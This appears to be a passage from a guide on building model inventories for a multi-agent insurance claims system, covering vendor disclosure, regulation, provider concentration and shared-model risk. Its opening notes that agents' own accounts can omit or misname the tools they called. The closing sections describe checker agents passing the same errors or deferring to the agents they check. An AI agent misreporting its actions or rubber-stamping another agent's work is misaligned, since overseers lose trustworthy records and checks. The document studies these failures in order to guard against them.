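Hao and Tan (2026) point out in *MCP Pitfall Lab* that an agent's own account can omit or misname the tools it called, and they rely on recorded traffic instead. The same caution makes sense when asking an agent which models it used, since it often has no way to determine which version is responding.

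A log of model calls will not show software that loads partway through a job. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework designed to record such software. Its three monitoring programs are called agents, but they follow fixed rules and do not learn. One records the installed software before a job starts, another tracks what the job loads while it runs, and the third assesses whether known vulnerabilities matter in that setting. The framework takes an inventory at the start, in the middle and just before the job writes its results, then merges the three inventories.

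Radanliev and colleagues compared the framework with ReproZip, SciUnit and ProvStore, three existing tools for recording how a computation ran. The test jobs anonymised data, processed data and trained simple statistical models. The main score measured how closely a repeat run matched the original in its results, software and vulnerability judgements. The framework scored 98.6% and added about 4% to the processor's load. ReproZip, the best of the other tools, scored 87.4%.

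That score favours the framework because the other tools were not designed to assess vulnerabilities. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and report the score's components separately. Repeat runs of the framework produced identical output files 96.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for ReproZip. When the researchers switched off the program that monitors running jobs, the inventory missed software that loaded late.

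None of this tested calls to language models, so it can't show how well the framework would find the models behind a group of agents. The repeated inventories are still worth copying, because if the letter writer loads L-letters only when the first letter of the day is due, an inventory taken before then would not include L-letters.

### When the system chooses models as it runs

So far each agent has had one model. Many systems are less tidy:

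- A **router** picks a model for each request, perhaps sending simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.
- A **fallback model** takes over when the usual one fails or is too busy.
- Some agents create other agents for a single task, and may choose their models too.

A fallback model is easy to miss because it may go unused for months. It can also change which agents share a model. Suppose the payment drafter normally uses Model A and falls back to Model B, which the fraud checker uses. The two agents normally share no model, but if the servers of Model A's provider, P1, fail, both will run on B. A log from before the failure would not show this.

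The remedy is to keep two lists for each agent: the models it is allowed to use and the models it has been observed using. The allowed list comes from code, configuration and the router's rules. The observed list comes from logs, with the dates of the first and last call to each model. For the claims system, part of the result might look like this:

| Agent | Allowed | Observed in October | Action |
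|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | A-mini at C | A-mini at C, B at C | Find out why B answered |
| Fraud checker | B at C | B at C | None |
| Payment drafter | A at P1, B at C as fallback | A at P1 | Keep B on the allowed list |

A model that is allowed but never observed should stay on the list as long as the system could still call it. One that is observed but not allowed needs an explanation, since someone may have changed a setting without updating the inventory, or a router may have an undocumented rule.

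For temporary agents, the template's entry should list every model the template permits. OpenTelemetry's format has a log entry for the creation of an agent, with fields for the agent's name, version and requested model. If every temporary agent has its template's name, the insurer can group thousands of them under one inventory entry.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) argues that bills of materials can show which models and tools exist, but not how an agent forms goals, calls tools or affects other agents during a run. This is right, so anyone investigating a wrongly paid claim will also need the logs. The paper's proposal keeps the inventory and adds run-time records to it.

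Finding out which models a system depends on is also easier than predicting its behaviour. The insurer only needs to know which models the router could pick, not which one it will pick for the next claim. An agent can normally call only the services it can reach over the network and has permission to use. The insurer can also send every call through a gateway, a server of its own that rejects calls to any model not on the allowed list.

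The objection is stronger when the insurer does not control which models are used. If it buys access to another company's router, and that company adds models at any time, the allowed list could be out of date within a day. The insurer can ask for a fixed set of models. If the company refuses, the entry should name the router, mark the full set of models as unknown and list those observed so far. An agent with open internet access and permission to run its own code is even harder to account for, because it could call a model service the insurer doesn't know about. The insurer would have to restrict that agent's network access before it could trust the allowed list.

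## Getting suppliers to disclose the models in their products

The payment reviewer, agent 6, is the only agent in the claims system that the insurer bought. The methods that worked on the other seven can trace it only as far as the web address of its vendor, V. The insurer's code contains a call to V's server, and its logs record that call and the decision returned. V's software calls the model from V's own servers, so that request never passes through the insurer's gateway.

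The gap matters because the reviewer can release smaller payments without asking a person, and it may run on Model A, the same model as the payment drafter whose work it checks.

Many companies already send their vendors a security questionnaire. The law firm Foley warns in *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* that the answers may describe a vendor's security programme without revealing the third-party model or cloud service that the product uses. The insurer will therefore have to ask about models directly.

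### What to ask

| Question | Too vague to record | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models can the product call, and in which exact versions? | "A leading language model" | A full version name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` |
| Who trained each model? | "Our AI partner" | The producer's name |
| Whose servers run it? | "A secure cloud" | The host's name and the service V uses |
| Which models take over if the usual one fails or is busy? | "We have full redundancy" | Every fallback model, or "none" |
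| Did anyone make the model from another model? | "It's our proprietary model" | The base model and its version, or "unknown" |
| How will you tell us about changes? | "We improve our models continually" | A number of days' notice before each change |

The questions should cover every model in the product, including any that reads documents or searches text. "Proprietary" needs a follow-up question, because a vendor that fine-tuned Model A can truthfully call the result its own model. The insurer should also record who answered and on what date. (Testing whether the answer is true is a separate job.)

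If V refuses to name its model, the insurer can ask a narrower question, such as whether the payment reviewer uses Model A or any model derived from it. A truthful "no" would settle the most important point without revealing which model V does use. The insurer could also ask about Models B and L, but together these questions would reveal to V which models the insurer's own agents run on.

### Published subprocessor lists

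The insurer can learn something before V replies, because many software vendors publish a list of their subprocessors, the other companies they use to process customers' personal data, and email customers when it changes. They do this because Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before bringing in another company to process that data. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must announce planned additions so that the customer can object.

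If V's list names P1 with the purpose "AI features", V probably uses a P1 model somewhere, but the list may cover all of V's products and is unlikely to give a model version. A list that names only C is weaker evidence, because C hosts models from both P1 and P2, and V may only rent ordinary servers there. If V runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the list may not name any model company.

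A subprocessor list is therefore better evidence of who hosts a model than of who produced it, and it doesn't show which model to record. But the insurer can use it to ask a question that is harder to avoid answering: "You list P1. Does the payment reviewer use it?" The change notices are also worth subscribing to, because a new AI company on the list may be the first sign that V is about to switch models.

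### Why suppliers hold back

Trade secrecy is the usual reason suppliers don't disclose the models in their products, and Friedman and Leiserson note that it often covers a model's lineage as well as its training data. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, exempted trade secrets from the contractor's documentation duties in a June 2026 draft of its AI contract clause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

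The argument is convincing for training data or for V's instructions to the model, which a competitor could copy, but much less so for the name of a model that anyone can buy. V may simply be worried that a customer who learns the product is mostly Model A plus some instructions might build its own.

Suppliers also worry that a component list would help attackers or expose sensitive information. When drafting its 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies file a bill of materials every year. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the department dropped this requirement after comments about the sensitivity of the information. Companies must instead certify that they have checked their supply chains, and keep the supporting documents in case officials ask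 for them. A model's name probably helps an attacker less than a full list of software versions, though an attacker who knew the name could practise attacks on the same model.

Some suppliers can't answer even if they want to. V may have bought its reviewing engine from another company that never named the model. BSA, a software industry association, similarly argued in its objection to a draft of the GSA clause that contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to the developers of language models. A small vendor is unlikely to get P1 to reveal how it trained Model A. But it should at least know that it is calling Model A, because its own software has to send the request somewhere.

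When a vendor won't hand over details directly, Foley suggests escrow, a third-party security review, or tiered disclosure under stricter confidentiality. For the insurer, the third party could compare both companies' model lists and report only whether they overlap.

### Marking facts as unknown or withheld

The 2021 SBOM elements had one category, "known unknowns", for anything missing. Organisations found it ambiguous, so in 2026 CISA split it into "unknown" and "withheld", which is for facts the author knows but leaves out. CISA also wants authors to have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have redacted, and it lets recipients treat a list as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

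The right label depends on who is writing the list, so V and the insurer can correctly enter different words for the same fact:

| What happened | V's list | Insurer's list |
|---|---|---|
| V knows the model but won't name it | Withheld | Unknown, with a note that V withheld it |
| V's own supplier never told V | Unknown | Unknown, with a note that V does not know |
| V names the model in confidence | The model's name, in a confidential copy | The model's name, or "withheld" in copies for outsiders |

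The note is worth the effort because the first two cases call for different actions. If V is withholding the name, the insurer can offer a confidentiality agreement. If V doesn't know the name, an agreement won't help until V has asked its own supplier. The insurer has also learned that V can't say what is approving its payments.

### What the law requires

Few of the current rules would make V answer the insurer. This was the position in early December 2026:

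| Rule | Status | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Authorities; users of the system get the instructions |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding now | Documentation of the model | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model |
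| EU Cyber Resilience Act | SBOM duty binding from 11 December 2027 | An SBOM for each product | Authorities, on request |
| US medical device law | Binding now | An SBOM for devices with cybersecurity risks | The Food and Drug Administration |
| GSA's AI clause | Binding on contractors whose contracts include it | Notices of changes and evidence of compliance | US government buyers |
| India's CERT-In guidelines | Guidance | Bills of materials, including AIBOMs | Depends on the contract |
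| G7 and CISA lists | Voluntary | Nothing, unless a law or contract adopts them | Depends on the contract |

Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require the maker of a high-risk system to document, among other things, how it used pre-trained systems from other companies, which should include the model inside the product. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, it may not help the insurer, because a tool that checks claim payments probably falls outside the Act's high-risk list, which includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

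Since August 2025, Article 53 has required producers of general-purpose models to give companies that build a model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, subject to protection for trade secrets. Most models under free and open-source licences are exempt. If V built its reviewer on Model A, P1 must give V this information, but Article 53 does not require V to pass it on to the insurer.

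**The Cyber Resilience Act** requires a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, according to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026). Manufacturers must show it to market surveillance authorities on a reasoned request, but have no general duty to publish it. Since 11 September 2026 they have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first report due within 24 hours. Trent points out that a manufacturer can hardly meet that deadline without knowing which components are in which products. The deadline therefore gives V a reason to keep a good component list, but not to share it.

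**India.** CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, explicitly covers AI in its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM*. As with the G7 list, a buyer who wants a supplier to follow the guidelines should write them into the contract.

In the United States, GSA's AI procurement clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency use it before formal rulemaking, as K. Sophie Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). A March draft would have made contractors identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final clause applies when the government is buying AI and generally excludes tools that contractors use internally.

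GSA's AI contract clause does cover products like V's. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists agentic systems among the covered products, if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must use their best efforts to vet subcontractors and show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations. GSA deleted the draft's separate definitions of a model's developer, service provider, integrator and operator, but an inventory still needs to distinguish those roles.

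### A duty to know

Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a smaller demand than an AIBOM. A law or contract would require suppliers to know what is in their products, answer questions about it and keep track of what they don't know, but would let them choose the format. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components without prescribing how to keep it.

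They expect two kinds of request. In the first, a customer or regulator tells the supplier about a risk, and the supplier has to work out whether its product is affected and what to do. In the second, the customer asks whether the product contains a particular component. The insurer's question about Model A is of the second kind. V would have to be able to answer it but could keep the rest of its list private, which removes much of the trade-secret objection.

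Friedman and Leiserson admit that the customer never sees the records and has to take the supplier's word that they exist and are good enough. They think contract law and the laws against false claims to the government would deter lying if the requirements were clear, and that outside certification could help. But they concede that a deliberately vague duty may give suppliers too little reason to collect and keep the data. The US government retreated from this kind of assurance in January 2026, when it withdrew the memos that had required agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis.

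Asking V is also impractical when a government order cuts off a model, as happened in June 2026, because all of V's customers would send it the same question on the same day. A customer with its own copy of the list could look up the answer.

Friedman and Leiserson therefore treat the duty to know as a first stage. Their sample legislation gives an official 540 days to set the minimum contents of an AIBOM and another 180 days to start requiring one in contracts. The two periods total almost two years, so for now the insurer has to rely on its own contract with V.

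### Contract terms

Foley recommends that a contract define the AIBOM's minimum contents and require an update whenever the vendor retrains the model or switches components. The vendor should also promise that the list is materially accurate and complete, accept an audit if a wrong entry contributes to a failure, and put matching duties on its own suppliers. Foley adds that a vendor's word alone may not be enough evidence in serious litigation, so the audit is worth insisting on.

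The insurer can copy some time periods from GSA's clause. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that a contractor replacing a model must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also give notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards, so the notice can arrive after the change has taken effect. The insurer should therefore ask V for notice before any planned switch.

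V can't promise more notice than its own provider gives it. GSA's clause allows for this by giving the contractor five business days to pass on the notice if another company retires the model. In the Zava example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` on 30 November, 61 days later. A vendor that forwarded the message promptly would leave its customers most of that time to test a replacement.

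For the payment reviewer, the central term could read:

> V will give the insurer a machine-readable list of every model the product can call, including fallback models, with each model's producer, exact version, host and base model. V will mark any missing fact as unknown or withheld. V will give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If a provider withdraws a model sooner, V will tell the insurer within one business day.

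The insurer has less bargaining power than the US government, so V may strike out the first sentence. The insurer could then ask V to accept a duty to know instead, using Friedman and Leiserson's sample wording. That wording requires the supplier to keep an inventory of the product's software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services, detailed enough to assess a newly discovered risk promptly. The insurer should add a deadline for answering questions about named models, such as two business days.

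If V refuses that too, the insurer can limit what the product is allowed to do, for example by lowering the amount above which a person must approve a payment. It could also build its own reviewer on a model it chooses.

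## Measuring dependence on one provider

Suppose V agrees to name its model, and the insurer learns that the payment reviewer runs on Model A, on P1's servers. The insurer also learns that H made the policy searcher's model from P3's Model L. It can now work out how heavily the claims system relies on each company. Friedman and Leiserson give this as one of the reasons for an organisation to keep such records.

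A concentration index gives a quick number for comparing systems. Deleting a provider from the inventory and checking what still works takes longer, but it is a much better guide to what would happen if that provider failed.

### The concentration index

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares. For a group of agents, a provider's share is the number of agents that rely on it divided by the total number of agents:

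HHI = (share of provider 1)² + (share of provider 2)² + …

The index would be 1 if all eight agents relied on one provider, and 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125 if each relied on a different one. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so a provider with four agents adds sixteen times as much to the index as a provider with one. The index also equals the chance that two agents picked at random, with repeats allowed, have the same provider.

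The inverse, 1/HHI, is the effective number of providers, meaning the number of equally large providers that would produce the same index. It is easier to explain to a manager than the index.

Before V answered, the insurer could only go by the company name attached to each model or product. That gave four agents to P1 and one each to P2, V, P3 and H:

(4/8)² + 4 × (1/8)² = 0.3125, or 3.2 effective providers

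With the new facts, V's agent counts towards P1 and H's model counts towards P3:

(5/8)² + (1/8)² + (2/8)² = 0.469, or 2.1 effective providers

The result also depends on which kind of provider the insurer counts:

| Counted by | Agents per company | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | P1 3, C 2, V 1, P3 1, public hub 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Name on the model or product | P1 4, P2 1, V 1, P3 1, H 1 | 0.3125 | 3.2 |
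| Producer | P1 5, P3 2, P2 1 | 0.469 | 2.1 |
| Host | P1 4, C 2, insurer 2 | 0.375 | 2.7 |

The producer row counts each fine-tuned model under the company that made its base model. The inventory lists the insurer as the producer of A-coverage and L-letters, but counting them under the insurer here would hide the reliance on P1 and P3. The host row includes the insurer's own servers because those servers can fail too.

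The effective number fell from 3.2 to 2.1 because the insurer learned more about the system, not because the system changed. Gaps in an inventory tend to make a system look more diverse than it is, because each unidentified model looks like a separate provider. A range is better than a single figure while facts are missing. Before V answered, the range was from 1.7, if agents 6 and 8 both used P1, to 3.2, if each used its own producer.

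Competition authorities use the same index with shares in percent, so 0.469 becomes about 4,690. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. That threshold is of little use for a small group of agents, since even eight agents spread as evenly as possible over six companies would score 1,875. The index is more useful for comparing two designs for the same system, or the same system in January and June.

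### Why a low index can mislead

P2 supplies the model for only one agent, the fraud checker, and adds 0.016 to the producer index. But every claim has to pass through the fraud checker before it reaches the payment drafter. If P2 withdrew Model B, the insurer would stop paying claims.

Spreading the agents over more companies can increase downtime. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time and providers fail independently. A chain of eight agents that all rely on one provider would be down for about two days a year. If each agent used a different provider, the index would fall to its minimum of 0.125, but an outage at any of the eight could stop the chain, which would be down for about fourteen days a year (1 − 0.995⁸ = 3.9%).

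More providers make a system more reliable only if one can take over from another, or if part of the work is useful without the rest. The index ignores both. (There is a separate argument for variety, which is that agents on different models may be less likely to make the same mistakes.)

### The removal test

The removal test takes account of the order of the work and of any fallback models:

1. List the functions that matter, such as paying a claim, and the agents that each function needs.
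2. Choose something that could disappear, such as a host, a producer or a single model. Delete every model entry that relies on it.
3. Check whether each agent still has a model on its allowed list. If it has none, the agent stops.
4. Count a function as surviving only if all its agents still run, or if a person or another agent can do the missing step.

The payment drafter is the only agent in the claims system with a fallback model, Model B at C. Without any manual help, the results are:

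| What disappears | Agents that stop | What the system can still do |
|---|---|---|
| P1's servers | 1, 3, 6 | Nothing for new claims |
| C's servers | 2, 4 | Open claims |
| The insurer's own servers | 7, 8 | Open claims and read documents |
| Model B | 4 | Everything up to the coverage decision |
| V | 6 | Everything up to drafting the payment |
| P3 | None | Everything |

The index was accurate for P1, which has the largest share and is also the worst provider to lose, but it was a poor guide to the others. P3 has twice as many agents as P2, yet the insurer could lose P3 without noticing because it keeps its own copies of P3's weights. If a court or government banned the use of P3's models, the insurer would also have to delete agents 7 and 8 from the list.

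The test also shows that the payment drafter's fallback does little good on its own. When P1's servers fail, the drafter switches to Model B as planned but receives no work, because the intake agent and the coverage analyst have stopped.

For step 4, the insurer should record how much of the work people could take over. Staff may be able to open only 200 claims a day by hand when 2,000 arrive, in which case calling the function "surviving" would overstate how much of it still works.

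A test on paper will miss any dependence that the inventory leaves out. The insurer can check the inventory by running a copy of the system and blocking P1 at its gateway for an hour. If the letter writer also stops, it has an unrecorded dependence on P1. The block won't affect V's product, so the insurer has to ask V to run the same test.

### Weighting by calls or by consequence

The index so far weights all agents equally. An insurer could instead weight them by how many model calls they make. Suppose an average claim takes 32 calls: 12 by the document reader, 10 by the policy searcher, 3 by the coverage analyst, 2 each by the intake agent and fraud checker, and 1 each by the other three.

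C's servers then handle 14 of the 32 calls, the insurer's own servers 11, and P1's 7. The host index falls only from 0.375 to 0.357, even though P1 has gone from the largest host to the smallest. Anyone who reports the index should therefore report the shares too.

Weighting by calls suits questions about capacity, such as how much traffic a second host would have to absorb. Weighting by spending is better for questions about price, since one call to a large model may cost as much as dozens to a small one. Neither measures harm well, because the payment reviewer makes only 1 call in 32 but is the agent that releases the money.

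Weighting by consequence can correct this, but the index then depends heavily on the consequence chosen. If the weight is the amount of money an agent can release without a person's approval, the payment reviewer has all the weight and the index is 1. If the weight is the number of letters sent to customers, the letter writer has all of it and P1 gets none. I would be wary of combining several such weights into one score, because nobody can tell what a change in that score means.

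### What disappeared in real cases

Recent events differ in how much a user had to delete from the inventory, and so in what would have kept its agents running:

| Event | Duration | What to delete | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days from order to general return | Two models, at every host | Any other model, including Anthropic's own |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Since March 2026 | Every Anthropic model, including those inside other products | A model from another producer |
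| Amazon Web Services outage, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | Everything that relied on the affected data centres | A second host or region |
| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | Almost 6 hours | Every service reached through Cloudflare | A route that avoided Cloudflare |

**The withdrawal.** On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one named company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that customers could not study the order because the government had not published it.

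Access returned in stages. The department authorised release to certain trusted partners before it lifted the controls. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on the platforms it controls, such as its own API, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A customer that bought the model through a cloud company would have needed to ask that company whether access was back, which is another reason to record the host.

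The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the producer of Claude, arose because Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The law that the Pentagon used lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier and also subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). A contractor would not have avoided this restriction by moving Claude to another host.

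The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products began on 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and ended on 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved to other models. Michael also said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that cites the BBC, the department had stopped using Claude by early October, and the removal ran past the deadline because Claude was in several systems.

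Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an interest in saying so because it supplies the Pentagon's Maven system, which had used Claude. Even if Sankar is right, the migration took about seven months, and few insurers could go that long without paying claims.

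The exclusion was still in force in late November. After losing in the D.C. Circuit in September, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. A federal court in California has ruled for Anthropic on a separate designation under another law, but that ruling does not cancel this exclusion. Contractors that have removed Claude should keep the old version of their inventory in case they are allowed to use Claude again.

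The Amazon disruption began late on 19 October 2025 in the company's northern Virginia data centres. It took down Perplexity, an AI search product that offers models from several producers. Perplexity would have looked well diversified in a count of model producers, but that diversity did not protect it when its host failed.

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. When its network failed on 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although OpenAI and Anthropic are separate producers. Cloudflare neither produced nor hosted those models, so neither version of the index would have counted it. An operator can include such companies in the removal test only if its inventory lists the services between its agents and their models.

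### How few producers most agents use

An organisation that buys agents from several vendors may still depend on only one or two model producers. The best public evidence is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), which documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers that had their own models.

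If each agent on the list used only one of those three families, the effective number of producers could not exceed three, however many brands a customer bought. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, chooses the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. A company that used it alongside ChatGPT would depend on the same producer for both products.

Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose models from different providers. Staufer and colleagues think this may make it easier to leave a provider, though the option helps only customers who have tested the alternative. They warn that shared reliance on a few models could create single points of failure through outages, price changes and declines in safety. They also see an advantage in this reliance, because evaluators can concentrate on those few models.

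The Index lists products but does not measure their use, so it cannot show what share of the world's agents would stop working if one producer failed. It leaves out specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents, and agents that companies build for themselves, so the insurer's claims system would not have qualified. The researchers also relied on public information, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries.

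### Registers of suppliers in finance

Financial regulators already collect information about shared dependence, though not about individual models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms, including banks and insurers, since January 2025. Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for computing and communications services. Supervisors can combine these registers to find providers that many firms rely on, which no single firm could do from its own records.

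In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical providers. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Large cloud companies host models for many customers, so the list covers the hosting part of the AI supply chain.

Several features of the DORA register would improve an AIBOM:

- Each provider has a standard identification code, and the register also records its ultimate parent company. Two subsidiaries of one group therefore don't look like independent providers.
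- For services that support critical or important functions, the firm lists relevant subcontractors and ranks them by their place in the chain. For the payment reviewer, V would have rank 1 and P1 rank 2.
- For those services, the firm also records how hard the provider would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan and what would happen if the service stopped.

The last of these is close to recording the results of a removal test, but the register has no field for a model or its base model. It could show that P1 supplies V without showing that the payment drafter and the payment reviewer both run on Model A. An insurer in the EU could connect the register to its AIBOM by using the same company codes in both.

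Article 29 of DORA also requires firms to assess concentration before they sign a contract for an important function. They have to consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether they already have several contracts with it or with closely connected companies. They must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different provider, but the law does not require them to buy duplicate services.

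### What a second provider costs

The price of the second model may be a small part of the cost, because the insurer pays for most calls only when it makes them. Most of the expense comes from keeping the alternative ready. The insurer has to adapt each agent's instructions to the second model, test the results on old claims and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. It also needs another contract and security review, and one more company will handle customers' medical details.

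Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. P1 holds the weights of A-coverage, so the insurer can't take them to C. The insurer would have to train another base model on the same claims, which is possible only if it kept the training data.

A rough calculation can show whether a backup is worth buying. Suppose a day without the claims system costs the insurer €20,000, and the insurer expects to lose P1's models for 19 days once every ten years. The average loss is €38,000 a year, so a backup costing €60,000 a year would not pay for itself. If the insurer expects the same loss every five years, the average is €76,000 a year and the backup is worth buying. Nobody has good data on how often such withdrawals happen, so the insurer should try several figures and see whether the decision changes.

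The removal test can reduce costs by showing which agents need a backup. To survive the loss of P1's servers, the insurer needs replacements for the intake agent, the coverage analyst and the payment reviewer. Replacing only two would waste money, since the chain would still stop. But staff could open urgent claims and approve payments by hand, so only the coverage analyst needs a second model.

Less expensive options cover some of the risks. A second host for the same model covers an outage and requires little new testing, and a second model from the same producer covers a withdrawal like the one in June 2026. Only a different producer, or a model on the insurer's own servers, would help if P1 became unavailable. Even then, capacity may be short, because so few producers are in wide use that P1's other customers would probably turn to the same alternatives on the same day. The insurer should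 ask whether C guarantees any capacity.

The choice of backup also affects the checks between agents. If V's product also falls back to Model B when P1 fails, the payment drafter and its reviewer will share a model again. The insurer could avoid this by moving the drafter's fallback to Model L on its own servers, after testing that L can do the job.

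## Judging whether agents that share a model will fail together

The claims system can fail while it is still running, because the payment drafter and the payment reviewer both use Model A. If Model A tends to overlook the excess on a policy (the part of a loss that the customer pays), the drafter may propose too much and the reviewer may approve it. Nobody would notice unless a person happened to check the payment.

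The inventory shows that the two agents share a model, but the insurer has to measure how often they make the same mistake.

### Monoculture collapse

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, uses the term **monoculture collapse** for cases where agents on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs because they share blind spots (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). It does most damage in systems that use several agents as a safeguard. In the paper's invented example, five agents look for financial fraud, all on fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents let the transactions through, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern.

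Agents can also agree on a mistake because one persuades the others, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. If the payment reviewer accepts the drafter's reasoning after reading it, switching the reviewer to another model may not help, but hiding the reasoning from the reviewer might.

Reid and colleagues suggest assessing how exposed a system is to shared failures by first asking whether its agents have the same base model, similar fine-tuning data and similar instructions. A good AIBOM shows whether the base model is the same. It can help with the other two questions if it lists the training datasets and each agent's instructions.

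They then suggest measuring how much the agents' answers differ, for instance by comparing their meaning or counting disagreements. They caution that two agents can put the same idea in different words and so look more diverse than they are. A bigger problem is that two excellent reviewers would also agree nearly all the time, so agreement is a bad sign only when the answer is wrong. The test they propose for the fraud example deals with this by giving all five agents the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud that the tester knows about, and looking for frauds that every agent passes with high confidence.

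The institute returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat a shared model as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes failures more likely. They suggest auditing which agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompting strategy, and then considering a wider mix of these, especially where a language model judges other agents' work. They present this as an option because the right controls depend on how much harm a failure could do. They don't ask for an AIBOM, but the audit would require much of the same information.

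They also point out that when agents from several organisations work together, no organisation can see which models the others use unless their agreement requires disclosure. The insurer was in that position until V named its model.

### Finding the pairs to test

The inventory records which agent checks which, in the `insurer:checks` property, and which base model each model came from. The insurer has filled in `insurer:checks` only for the payment reviewer so far, but other agents may check work as part of their jobs. Suppose the coverage analyst also checks the document reader's figures, and the fraud checker takes a second look at the coverage decision. The query is then short:

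```python
checks = [("agent-6", "agent-5"),
          ("agent-3", "agent-2"),
          ("agent-4", "agent-3")]

for checker, checked in checks:
    a, b = base_models(checker), base_models(checked)
    if a & b:
        result = "shared base model"
    elif any(m.startswith("unknown") for m in a | b):
        result = "cannot tell"
    else:
        result = "different base models"
    print(checker, checked, result)
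```

The function `base_models` looks up every model on an agent's allowed list and returns the identifiers of the base models behind them. If the producer trained a model from scratch, the function returns that model's own identifier. For the claims system, the results are:

| Checker | Agent it checks | Base models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reviewer | Payment drafter | A; A, with B as fallback | Shared base model |
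| Coverage analyst | Document reader | A; unknown | Cannot tell |
| Fraud checker | Coverage analyst | B; A | Different base models |

The identifiers should omit the version, so that two versions of Model A count as shared. Using the allowed list instead of the observed list also catches pairs that would share a model only during an outage. Each unknown model needs its own label, as before. The insurer should treat "cannot tell" as "shared" until it knows whether P1 made A-mini from A.

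A query for pairs can miss a longer chain. The intake agent, the coverage analyst, the payment drafter and the payment reviewer all depend on Model A, so if the intake agent misreads an email, three of the later agents may misread it too. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A more useful query therefore lists every agent upstream of the payment reviewer that has the same base model, as well as the agent it officially checks.

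### How much a second check is worth

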